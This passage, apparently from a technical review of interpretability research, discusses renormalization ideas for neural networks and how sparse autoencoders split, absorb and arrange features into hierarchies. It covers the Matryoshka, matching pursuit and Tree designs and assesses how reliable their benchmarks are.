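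They merged adjacent neurons into 250 blocks and averaged the couplings between nearest neighbours and between next-nearest neighbours, before and after merging. They repeated this at 13 epochs and with five settings of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They then fitted a linear rule for how merging changed the two averages. Along the rule's two characteristic directions, differences grew by factors of 1.57 and 1.62. They used these factors to calculate five exponents for behaviour near the transition and compared the exponents with direct measurements.

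| What the exponent describes | From merging neurons | Measured directly |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in loss between runs near the transition | 0.556 | 0.549 |
| Change in total weight size after the transition | 0.503 | 0.545 |
| Variation in total weight size between runs | 0.438 | 0.480 |
| Sharpening of the transition in larger tasks | 1.444 | 1.400 |
| Response of weight size to weight decay | 1.870 | 2.001 |

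The calculated and measured exponents differ by 1.2% to 9.7%. This is the closest match among these studies between a coarse-graining of actual neurons and independent measurements. But it is weaker evidence than five separate successes would be, because all five calculated exponents come from the same two growth factors and the assumption that the row is one-dimensional. The direct measurements in the first three rows of the table also each cover only about a threefold range of distances from the transition, which is short for establishing a power law.

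The growth factors also depend on a convention. Chen and colleagues defined a block's spin as the mean of its two neurons' spins. If they had used the sum, every merged coupling would have been a quarter as large, both factors would have been about 0.4, and the same directions would have counted as irrelevant. In physics, units of measurement and the requirement of a fixed point help settle such choices. Greenspan and colleagues note that the principles for rescaling a neural network are still unknown.

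The study uses renormalization to describe how a transition unfolds, but it identifies no details that are safe to ignore. Both directions were relevant by the study's convention, and the researchers had already reduced the couplings to two averages, a choice not based on renormalization.

### The guarantee that researchers want

Greenspan and colleagues want to turn this work into tools for inspecting AI systems. They distinguish implicit renormalization, the coarse-graining a network itself performs during training or while processing an input, from explicit renormalization, which a researcher applies afterwards. Clustering neurons and choosing the dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder are both explicit methods. A good explicit method should follow the network's own levels of detail and stop at the finest structure the network has learned.

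Their central requirement is separation of scales. If the coarse variables are held fixed, no change in the discarded directions should alter a chosen output by more than a known amount ε. They consider a probabilistic version more attainable, in which the discarded components have a small, quantified influence given the coarse description. Their paper proposes this guarantee as a goal and doesn't prove it for any network.

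The chain of spins has such a guarantee. Holding one spin fixed gives a spin r places away an average of tanh^r K in the same direction. With K = 1, flipping the fixed spin therefore changes the average of a spin 20 places away by less than 0.01. Physicists have proved separation of scales for some idealised systems and confirmed it by measurement in others.

These results usually depend on locality, meaning that each variable interacts mainly with those near it. A poor choice of coarse-graining can destroy locality even in a simple magnet. Summing out every second spin of a two-dimensional grid gives an exact description, but it includes direct couplings between distant spins. Dropping those couplings makes the description simple again, but no longer exact. It is harder to know whether a scheme preserves locality in a neural network, where the meaning of "near" is uncertain. Greenspan and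 colleagues hope that different reasonable schemes will lead to similar coarse descriptions, as they often do in physics.

Some bounds for networks exist, but they are either narrow or too loose. Hong and colleagues prove a limit on how strongly a network trained on coarse labels responds to a subclass feature, but only for two-layer networks and idealised images. For a deeper ReLU network, multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can amplify a change gives a true worst-case bound. But if each of 30 layers can double a change, this bound allows the output to change by about a billion times as much as the input. The formula of Howard and colleagues describes typical behaviour far more precisely, but it is an approximation that applies only under certain conditions, and they give no bound on its error.

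A detail can also shrink under coarse-graining and still have a decisive effect. Physicists call such details dangerously irrelevant. Suppose the energy of a magnet with magnetisation m is −m² + um⁴, where u is a positive number that shrinks as the description becomes coarser. The energy is lowest when m = 1/√(2u), which is about 7 for u = 0.01 and about 71 for u = 0.0001. Setting u to zero because it is small would remove the minimum and let the magnetisation grow without limit.

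Networks could contain something similar, since the fine-tuned language model that Staats and colleagues studied relied on the smallest singular values of its weight matrices. Greenspan and colleagues list four possible explanations for when discarding detail changes an important output: the network has a dangerously irrelevant feature, or the researcher chose the wrong scale, put the cutoff in the wrong place, or used a measure of relevance that doesn't suit the task.

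They propose checking for separation of scales by disturbing the supposedly irrelevant directions and measuring how much the outputs change. They also want to begin with artificial data whose hierarchy is known, so that researchers can check whether a method recovers the right levels. A method could pass these tests and still discard a feature that matters. If the feature matters on one input in a million, a test on 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing it.

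## Why do larger sparse autoencoders find narrower features?

For sparse autoencoders, "coarse to fine" refers to dictionary size, since larger dictionaries usually contain narrower latents. A larger dictionary may have room for fine distinctions that the network makes but a smaller dictionary leaves out. But the sparsity penalty also favors narrow latents, so it could produce them even if the network has no matching features.

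### From one latent to many

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first described feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Some latents responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64. The dictionary with 4,096 had three, of which one fired mainly on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that decode to readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

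The larger dictionary split letters from digits, a distinction nobody had been looking for, and the split matched a real difference in the model's predictions. The model reads a run of digits as a single token, so another digit token rarely comes next, and the digit latent gave digits a much lower score than the letter latent did.

The latents did not form a neat tree, because latents at one size could merge as well as split to form those at the next. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise.

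Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The two larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the smallest, so these were new latents rather than parts of a broader one that had split.

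Rarity explains some of these additions. A concept had a 50% chance of getting its own latent when its frequency in the text was slightly below 1/n, where n is the number of latents that ever fired (about 12 million in the largest dictionary). By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion such latents. Narrow concepts are usually rarer than the broad ones that contain them, so they tend to appear only in larger dictionaries. For example, Claude could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

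### The arithmetic of absorption

The sparsity penalty can also make a broad latent stop firing where it should. Suppose a parent direction p is present on every input in some collection, and a child direction c, at right angles to p, is present on a fraction q of them. For example, p could represent "starts with S" and c the word "short". The dictionary {p, c} needs both latents when the child is present, so it uses 1 + q latents on average. The dictionary {p, p + c} reconstructs the activations equally well with one latent per input, because p + c fires alone when the child is present and p fires alone otherwise. If "short" makes up a tenth of the words, the averages are 1.1 and 1.

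The penalty therefore favours {p, p + c}, where the parent latent doesn't fire on the child's inputs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption. Someone looking at examples where the parent latent fires would probably label it "starts with S", when it really means "starts with S but isn't 'short'".

Under the standard penalty on coefficients, with directions of length 1, the blended latent has a penalty of √2, so the average penalty falls less, from 1 + q to about 1 + 0.41q.

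Chanin and colleagues proved that the loss falls all the way from no absorption to full absorption. Let the two directions be p and c + δp, where δ runs from 0 to 1. When both features are present, the coefficients are 1 − δ and 1, which gives

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c.

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the average sum of the coefficients is 1 + q(1 − δ), which shrinks steadily as δ grows. (Rescaling the directions to length 1, which the proof omits, doesn't change the conclusion.) Gradient descent can therefore reach full absorption in small steps that each lower the loss.

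They confirmed this in a simulation with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent, even though it had a latent for each feature. Absorption was only partial when the parent's strength varied. On a typical input containing the child, the parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1, and it did not fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75.

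Many newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, allow a fixed number of latents, k, to be active on each input instead of penalising coefficients. *C²R* (2026) argues that TopK favours splitting and absorption too, since merging two latents into one frees one of the k places for another latent.

### A latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models by studying spelling, where the correct answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" followed by a new word. They trained probes to identify the new word's first letter from the activations, then compared the probes with latents from a public collection of dictionaries of about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. No dictionary's latents matched the probes' accuracy.

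One latent seemed to detect words beginning with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of S-words it detects with the share of its firings that are correct, was 0.81 out of 1. But it didn't fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent normally would.

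Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than doing the same to any other latent. When the researchers first removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was thus using the broad direction even on "short", so the exception came from the dictionary rather than the network.

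To measure how common this is, they counted the words that the probe classified correctly but on which the main latents did not activate and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, activated instead. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including some for Llama and Qwen models, and the rate increased with both dictionary size and sparsity. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the highest average rates in a broad sweep of dictionaries were about 0.35. This method probably undercounts absorption, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's role. Since no choice of size or sparsity eliminated the problem, researchers have also tried changing the design of the SAE.

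Some splits are harmless. In one dictionary, the feature "starts with L" had split into one latent for capital L and another for lower-case l. Together, the two latents still covered the broad feature, and capitalisation is a real difference between words.

### Narrow latents without a hierarchy

The sparsity penalty can produce narrow latents even when no feature contains another. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine has room for every combination, so it can describe the same object with one latent, "blue square". This description is sparser, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

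*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) identifies another cause. A feature that occupies several dimensions must split if the reconstruction has to be accurate but fewer latents than dimensions may be active together. For example, language models place the days of the week on a circle, which is two-dimensional. Suppose only one latent may be active at a time and the latents' directions are evenly spaced around the circle. With n latents, the reconstruction loses at most sin²(180°/n) of the activation's squared length, which is 15% for 8 latents, 4% for 16 and 1% for 32. Each doubling gives narrower latents that reconstruct the circle better, but the network still has a single two-dimensional feature. If two latents could be active together, three directions 120° apart would reconstruct every point exactly.

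A better training score for a larger dictionary is weak evidence that its extra latents represent real features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes artificial data whose underlying features have no multi-scale structure. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents scored better on these data than the best possible dictionary with two latents.

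### Is there a right dictionary size?

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of features that can't be divided further. Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE dictionaries are complete by moving latents between them, a method they call stitching. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

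If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduces reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented the information, and the new latent can replace one or more old ones. Novel latents usually had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary.

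By this measure, 657 of the latents in the dictionary of 1,536 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent fired than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's was only 0.29 higher. Small dictionaries therefore miss some information altogether. But other latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble the latents for "blue" and "square".

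To find out whether latents can be divided further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and represented each direction with about four of them. For the Albert Einstein latent, these included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked that latent out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

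Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size gives canonical units, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. The stitching results clearly show that small dictionaries are incomplete, but the evidence that large ones contain mere combinations is weaker. In the geometry that Park and colleagues described, a child's vector includes its parent's, so even a genuine "Einstein" feature would contain a "scientist" part. The meta-SAE also accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and what is specific to Einstein could be in the remaining 45%.

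### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE recovered a unique set of features, its random starting weights should not affect which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in those weights. Each latent has an encoder vector, which detects it in an activation, and a decoder vector, which adds it to the reconstruction. They matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the total similarity of the pairs. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder vectors gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

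Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents each for a layer of Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries for the same Pythia layer, an average of about 35% of the latents in each still appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched latents had clear interpretations, such as one for abbreviated country names in court case citations.

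The overlap fell as the dictionaries grew, whereas one would expect it to rise if larger SAEs were converging on a single list of features. SAEs with a penalty on coefficients shared more latents than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common. Allowing more latents to be active normally reduces absorption, but it also reduced the overlap, so Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement.

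But matching latents one to one can exaggerate differences. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues show in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) that two latents can have identical directions but never fire on the same input, or have perpendicular directions but fire together on every input. Suppose a latent splits into n parts that have the same direction and divide its activation energy (its average squared activation) equally. Each part's activations then have a similarity of 1/√n to the original's, which is 0.71 for two parts and 0.58 for three. With a threshold of 0.7, a comparison of activations would find no match after a three-way split, even though the parts together cover exactly the same inputs as the original.

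Suvorikova and colleagues instead distribute each latent's energy over several counterparts in the other dictionary. In an idealised case of absorption, the share of the parent's energy assigned to the child's latent equals the share that the child absorbed. When they compared SAEs with different seeds in four language models, low-energy latents contributed substantially to the mismatch in larger dictionaries.

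### Separating the penalty from the network

Varying the number of active latents while keeping the dictionary size fixed would help separate the two explanations. If a broad latent disappears only when few latents may be active, the sparsity constraint causes the loss. If narrow latents remain alongside the broad one when many latents may be active, they are more likely to reflect distinctions in the network.

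Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, carried out a version of this test. They assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features and prove, under further conditions, that a dictionary with a suitable number of active latents recovers the most common features first and adds rarer ones as it grows. Broad features can disappear temporarily as the dictionary grows. Suppose "pet", "dog" and "cat" are all atomic features. With one latent for all three, an SAE learns a direction close to "pet". With two, it learns "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can represent each feature separately, so the broad latent returns.

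Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. For one of these models, the table shows how often the latent that best detects inputs beginning with "a" fired on inputs with each pair of opening letters.

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
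| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of the missing inputs. Each latent's direction mixed the pair's own direction with the general direction for "a", as expected from the arithmetic of absorption. The largest dictionary had latents for all four pairs as well as the broad latent.

The broad latent returned as dictionaries grew, but Peng and colleagues had also raised the number of active latents from 32 in the small dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When they allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 as well, the dip in the middle disappeared. This suggests that the tight limit on active latents, more than dictionary size, had removed the broad latent.

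Elsewhere too, the larger dictionaries contained about as many broad latents as the small ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. Of the directions in the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73% in one model and 69% in the other had a close match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries that Peng and colleagues trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas sets of principal components usually shared none and never more than 15%.

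These figures suggest more stability than Paulo and Belrose found, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Peng and colleagues compared small dictionaries with larger ones, which offer more candidates for a match, and did not require both of a latent's vectors to match. Their results also come from embedding models, and a language model's activations at individual tokens may behave differently. In addition, no one knows in advance how many latents should be active in a real network.

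Intervening on the network could show whether a family of narrow latents represents separate features. If Claude's eleven San Francisco latents do, changing only the part specific to one of them should alter the model's predictions in a distinctive way. Chanin's experiment showed that the broad part of the "short" latent affected spelling, but it did not test what the narrow part does.

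## Can one dictionary hold both broad and narrow features?

When an SAE has too few active latents, narrower latents replace broad ones, and nobody knows how many active latents a real network needs. Researchers have therefore redesigned the SAE so that one dictionary can keep "bird" and "canary" as separate latents. In these designs, "coarse first" describes the order of latents within a dictionary, or the order in which an encoder picks them for one input, not the order in which the network learned its features.

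### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a design named after Russian nesting dolls. The researcher chooses a list M of increasing sizes, for example 2,048, 6,144 and so on up to 65,536. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, the first 6,144 must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. Apart from a constant vector and a small term that keeps latents from falling silent for good, the loss for an activation y is

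Σ ‖y − (z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ)‖², summed over every size m in M,

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i and zᵢ its coefficient. There is no penalty on the coefficients. In the main experiments, the SAE instead kept the largest coefficients in each batch of inputs, so that a fixed number of latents were active per input on average. This rule is called BatchTopK.

The earlier parent-and-child example of absorption shows why the nested loss protects broad latents. The parent direction p is present on every input, and the child direction c, at a right angle to p, is present on a fraction q of inputs. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a single latent, which points along p. If this latent fires on every input, the smallest dictionary misses only the child, and its average squared error is q. If the child's latent absorbs the parent direction, the first latent doesn't fire on inputs that contain the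 child. The smallest dictionary then misses both directions on those inputs, and its error is 2q. The full dictionary reconstructs every input perfectly in both cases. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent on the child's inputs, but the nested loss also counts the smallest dictionary's error, which absorption doubles.

This protection works only if the parent and the child enter at different sizes. Two latents that both enter between 30,720 and 65,536 appear only in the last term of the loss, so nothing stops one from absorbing part of the other. Absorption therefore depends on the number of nested sizes. Bussmann and colleagues found more absorption with three sizes than with five. Ten sizes reduced it slightly further, but the latents became harder to interpret and the language model predicted text less well from the reconstructions.

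The full dictionary loses some accuracy because the early latents have to be useful on their own and can't specialise freely. The table compares two SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents, of which an average of 40 are active per token.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

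Training with five nested sizes took about 50% longer. When more latents were active, the language model predicted text about equally well from either kind of reconstruction.

In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one latent that fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" because a separate latent fired on that name instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its latent for female words still fired on both names.

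Researchers can choose how strongly the dictionary favours broad latents. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the larger sizes more weight in the loss, the language model's predictions improved and absorption increased. An ordinary SAE is the extreme case, since its loss includes only the full size.

### Picking latents in sequence

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead of the loss. An ordinary encoder computes all the coefficients at once, but theirs uses matching pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm that picks one latent at a time. It finds the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what remains (the residual).

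Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and there are three latents of unit length. One represents "animal" and another represents what distinguishes birds from other animals. The third, "kitchen", is unrelated in meaning, but its direction overlaps with the other two because of superposition.

| Latent | Direction | Dot product with (3, 1) | Dot product with the residual (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
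| Bird | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 0.8 |

In step one, the algorithm picks "animal" with a coefficient of 3 and subtracts (3, 0), which leaves (0, 1). In step two, it picks "bird" with a coefficient of 1, and nothing remains. An encoder that picked the two features with the largest products with the original activation would have chosen "animal" and "kitchen".

After each step, the residual is at a right angle to the latent just subtracted. This suits the geometry Park and colleagues described, in which the part a child feature adds is at a right angle to its parent. Each step also reduces the squared error by the square of the chosen dot product, so a researcher can run the algorithm for more or fewer steps without retraining the SAE.

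However, the algorithm picks the latent that fits the input best, which isn't necessarily the broadest. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) and the dictionary contains "animal" at (1, 0) and a blended latent, "animal and bird", at (0.71, 0.71). The dot products are 1 and 1.41, so matching pursuit picks the blended latent and finishes in one step. Absorption occurs again because "animal" never fires. Training minimises only the final reconstruction error, which doesn't rule out the blended latent.

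### Linking a child to its parent

Neither design records which narrow latents fall under which broad ones. A researcher with a Matryoshka SAE knows that latent 500 came from a smaller dictionary than latent 40,000, but not whether one is a subcategory of the other. Researchers usually look for such pairs afterwards by checking whether the broad latent fires on nearly all the inputs where the narrow one does.

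*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) showed that this test accepts unrelated pairs. One latent fired on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". The test counted a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" as one of its children, because the time latent happened to fire weakly on those words too. Another latent had no clear meaning but passed as the parent of many others because it fired on 20% of all tokens. These are real examples of the problem Park showed with random nested sets, that inclusion alone doesn't make a category.

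Cao and colleagues therefore added a second condition. They trained a probe to recognise the inputs where the child fires, and took the probe's direction d* as the true direction of the child's concept. A pair's score is the smaller of d*·d_child and d*·d_parent, so it is high only if both latents help to build the child's concept. The "Republican" latent scored much lower with the time latent than the time latent's genuine children did.

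Their Tree SAE builds the links into the dictionary. It arranges latents in layers and assigns each one either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. Three mechanisms shape the tree during training:

- A gate sets a child's coefficient to zero on every input where its parent is silent.
- The loss, like Matryoshka's, adds up the reconstruction errors of the first layer, the first two layers and so on.
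- Every few thousand steps, the training program moves children that have stopped firing to parents that need more of them.

The program divides the children among the parents based on each parent's total error on the inputs where it fires, making the smallest error per child as large as possible. For example, if two parents have errors of 12 and 4 and there are four children, the first parent gets three and the second gets one, so each has an error of 4 per child. In one test, about 8% of the latents in the third layer were dead without this step, and almost none were dead with it.

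The gate removes the benefit of absorption between linked latents. If "starts with S" doesn't activate on "short", its child for "short" can't activate either, so the SAE can't use either one to reconstruct the word. A latent without a parent can still absorb part of another. The design also allows only one parent per latent, so "canary" can go under "bird" or "pet" but not both. Bricken and colleagues had already found that latents from dictionaries of different sizes don't form a neat tree.

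*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) links broad and narrow latents differently, giving each broad latent its own small SAE that runs only when the broad latent is active. A word can enter this hierarchy by its spelling rather than its meaning. For "Bayesian", the broad latent that fires most strongly responds to mathematical terms such as "Jacobian" and "Dirichlet". But the narrow latent whose top words include "Bayesian" and "bays" belongs to a different broad latent, which responds to tokens spelled "Ba".

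*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites another design that learns latents and the links between them at the same time, producing a forest of separate trees. Greenspan and colleagues list a forthcoming paper by Mack and others on probabilistic SAEs, which use directed acyclic graphs (networks of one-way links without loops). In such a graph, "canary" can have two parents, which a tree doesn't allow.

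### Tests where the hierarchy is known

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations built from directions they choose. Bussmann and colleagues used a tree of 20 features in which a child could occur only with its parent. An ordinary SAE with 20 latents absorbed parents into their children. A Matryoshka SAE of the same size recovered directions close to the true ones, and its parent latents fired regardless of which child was present.

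Costa and colleagues adapted this test by making sibling features resemble one another to varying degrees. Their tree had 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Ordinary SAEs again absorbed the parents. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart, but it wrongly made siblings point away from one another. Matching pursuit recovered both relations as long as the siblings were not too similar.

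The Matryoshka loss may explain the distortion. Suppose a parent p has three children, c₁, c₂ and c₃, all at right angles and of length 1, and exactly one of them is always present with the parent. If the smallest dictionary has room for one latent, its best direction is the average activation, p + (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/3. Using this instead of p lowers its squared error from 1 to 2/3. The remainder for the first child is then (2c₁ − c₂ − c₃)/3, and any two such remainders have a cosine of −0.5. The full dictionary can reconstruct every input exactly with two active latents using either these directions or the original ones, so the nested loss favors these only because they reduce the smallest dictionary's error.

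Matching pursuit did much worse on a larger test, where it reconstructed well without learning the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) packed 16,384 features into 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. They trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, so even a perfect one could hold only a quarter of the features. The Matryoshka SAEs' latents matched the true features best, both in direction and in when they fired, even though their reconstructions were poor.

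Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to superposition, which lets a flexible encoder shrink the residual by using the overlaps between directions. Costa's tree had only 20 features, so matching pursuit had far less opportunity to do this. No design came close to a perfect score.

Both tests assume that features are directions and that the tree is regular. Percolation theory describes a less regular hierarchy, which forms when neighbouring points of a grid are linked at random. The clusters are small at first, but with enough links one of them dominates. Near the threshold where this happens, there are clusters of all sizes, with large ones much rarer than small ones. A large cluster is a fractal, in which a few links join subclusters that are themselves made of smaller subclusters.

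Aryeh Brill, one of Greenspan's co-authors, models data as such clusters on a high-dimensional grid, where each point is a possible input. Greenspan and colleagues explain that a network could describe these data efficiently with sparse features that identify an input's cluster, then its subcluster, and so on. The clusters form a hierarchy of groups and subgroups, as in a taxonomy, but chance determines how large each group is and how it divides. Brill has published code that generates such datasets.

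None of the comparisons above used percolation data. Using it would add a step that they leave out, because someone would have to train a network on the data before applying the SAE to the network's activations. The true hierarchy of the inputs would be known, but the network might not have learned it. An SAE that failed to recover the clusters might therefore be faulty, or it might correctly describe a network that doesn't represent them.

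### Scores on language models

Cao and colleagues compared four designs on GPT-2 small, using about 24,000 latents for one layer and an average of 32 to 80 active latents. Matryoshka and Tree SAEs had much less splitting and absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE. Matching pursuit had significantly more than TopK but gave the best reconstructions, as one would expect if its encoder tends to select blended latents that fit an input in one step. The Tree SAE came second in reconstruction, ahead of TopK and Matryoshka.

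To count genuine parent–child pairs, Cao and colleagues checked whether both latents were among the five whose directions best matched the probe for the child. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than the other designs. The comparison favored Tree SAEs because the researchers had designed the loss to satisfy the same condition, and had proved in a simplified case that it tends to do so. Some linked pairs still failed the test, and Tree SAEs had more dead latents than the other designs despite the reallocation.

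Bussmann and colleagues also reported that Matryoshka SAEs were better at isolating single concepts, as measured by two scores. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether deleting latents associated with a misleading clue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, improves the classifier. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether deleting the latents for one class harms only the probe for that class.

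In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) concluded that researchers should stop using both scores. When calculated by deleting 500 latents, the scores fell as the SAE trained, which would mean that training made it worse. When Chanin measured the same SAE five times with different random seeds, the TPP score for 50 deleted latents varied by 23% of its mean. These results remove some of the original evidence for Matryoshka SAEs.

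Probes provide better evidence, but small differences in their scores can be misleading. Bussmann and colleagues trained classifiers on the single most relevant latent for each of 35 tasks, and Matryoshka beat BatchTopK at every level of sparsity. Chanin found that a difference of less than about 3.5 percentage points between two single runs on this kind of score could be noise. A newer version with 113 datasets was the most reliable score in the audit, but even it did not reliably separate similar designs. When Chanin varied only the number of nested levels in a Matryoshka SAE, just seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction.

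The audit didn't cover absorption, because the absorption score measures one particular fault rather than general quality. The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is large, and Cao's experiments on another model agree with it. But this evidence concerns only spelling, where the parent is a first letter and the child is a word. On models trained on chess and Othello, where researchers know what the board features should be, Matryoshka SAEs were no better than other designs, and slightly worse when many latents were active. The evidence is therefore strong that nested dictionaries keep broad latents in language models, but weaker that they find better features in general.

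### The argument from agreement

The small dictionaries in a Matryoshka SAE learn coarse features, and matching pursuit tends to pick coarse features in its early steps. Greenspan and colleagues argue that this coarse-to-fine structure is more likely to be intrinsic to the network's representations because two different methods recover it.

There isn't enough evidence that matching pursuit and Matryoshka agree. To show that they do, someone would have to train both on the same activations and check whether the latents that matching pursuit picks early match those in the smallest Matryoshka dictionary. The existing comparisons suggest considerable disagreement. On GPT-2, matching pursuit lost broad latents more often than an ordinary SAE did, while Matryoshka kept them. On the large artificial dataset, one of the two designs recovered the true features best and the other worst.

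Even if the methods did agree, the reason might be a shared bias towards directions that account for much of the activation's squared length. Such directions exist whether or not the features form a hierarchy. Suppose two unrelated features lie at right angles, one present on half the inputs with strength 1 and the other on 1% of inputs with strength 3. A dictionary with one latent reduces its average squared error by 0.5 if it represents the common feature and by 0.09 if it represents the rare one. Matryoshka therefore puts the common feature first, although neither feature contains the other. If the rare feature had strength 10, the reduction would be 1 and the rare feature would come first, because variance determines the order, as it does in the theory of Saxe and colleagues.

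However, Matryoshka ranks a latent by its contribution to the whole dataset, while matching pursuit ranks it by its strength on one input. On an input that contains both features, matching pursuit would pick the rare one first even at strength 3. Agreement between the methods would be more informative in cases like this, where their preferences differ.

Greenspan and colleagues also suggest that networks may compute coarse concepts before devoting resources to finer ones. Matching pursuit can't test this because its steps run in the encoder, after the network has computed the activation. The order of those steps needn't match any order inside the network.

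One control would be to apply both methods to an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with TopK SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, comparing trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with versions that had random weights. They had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description predicted where the latent fired. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. When they replaced the input with fresh noise for every token, the scores fell to nearly chance.

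Interpretable latents can therefore come from the text alone, since even random layers preserve information about which word they received. But Heap and colleagues found that most latents in random networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range.

A hierarchical SAE trained on an untrained network should still rank latents from common words to rare ones, because word frequencies are in the text. It shouldn't place a latent for "animal" above latents for "canary" and "salmon", because random word vectors give those words nothing in common. If the small Matryoshka dictionaries contained categories like this only for the trained network, training must have put them there. Heap and colleagues also used a network that kept its trained word vectors but had everything else randomised. Training Matryoshka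 or Tree SAEs on that network could help distinguish a hierarchy already present in the word vectors from one that the layers build.

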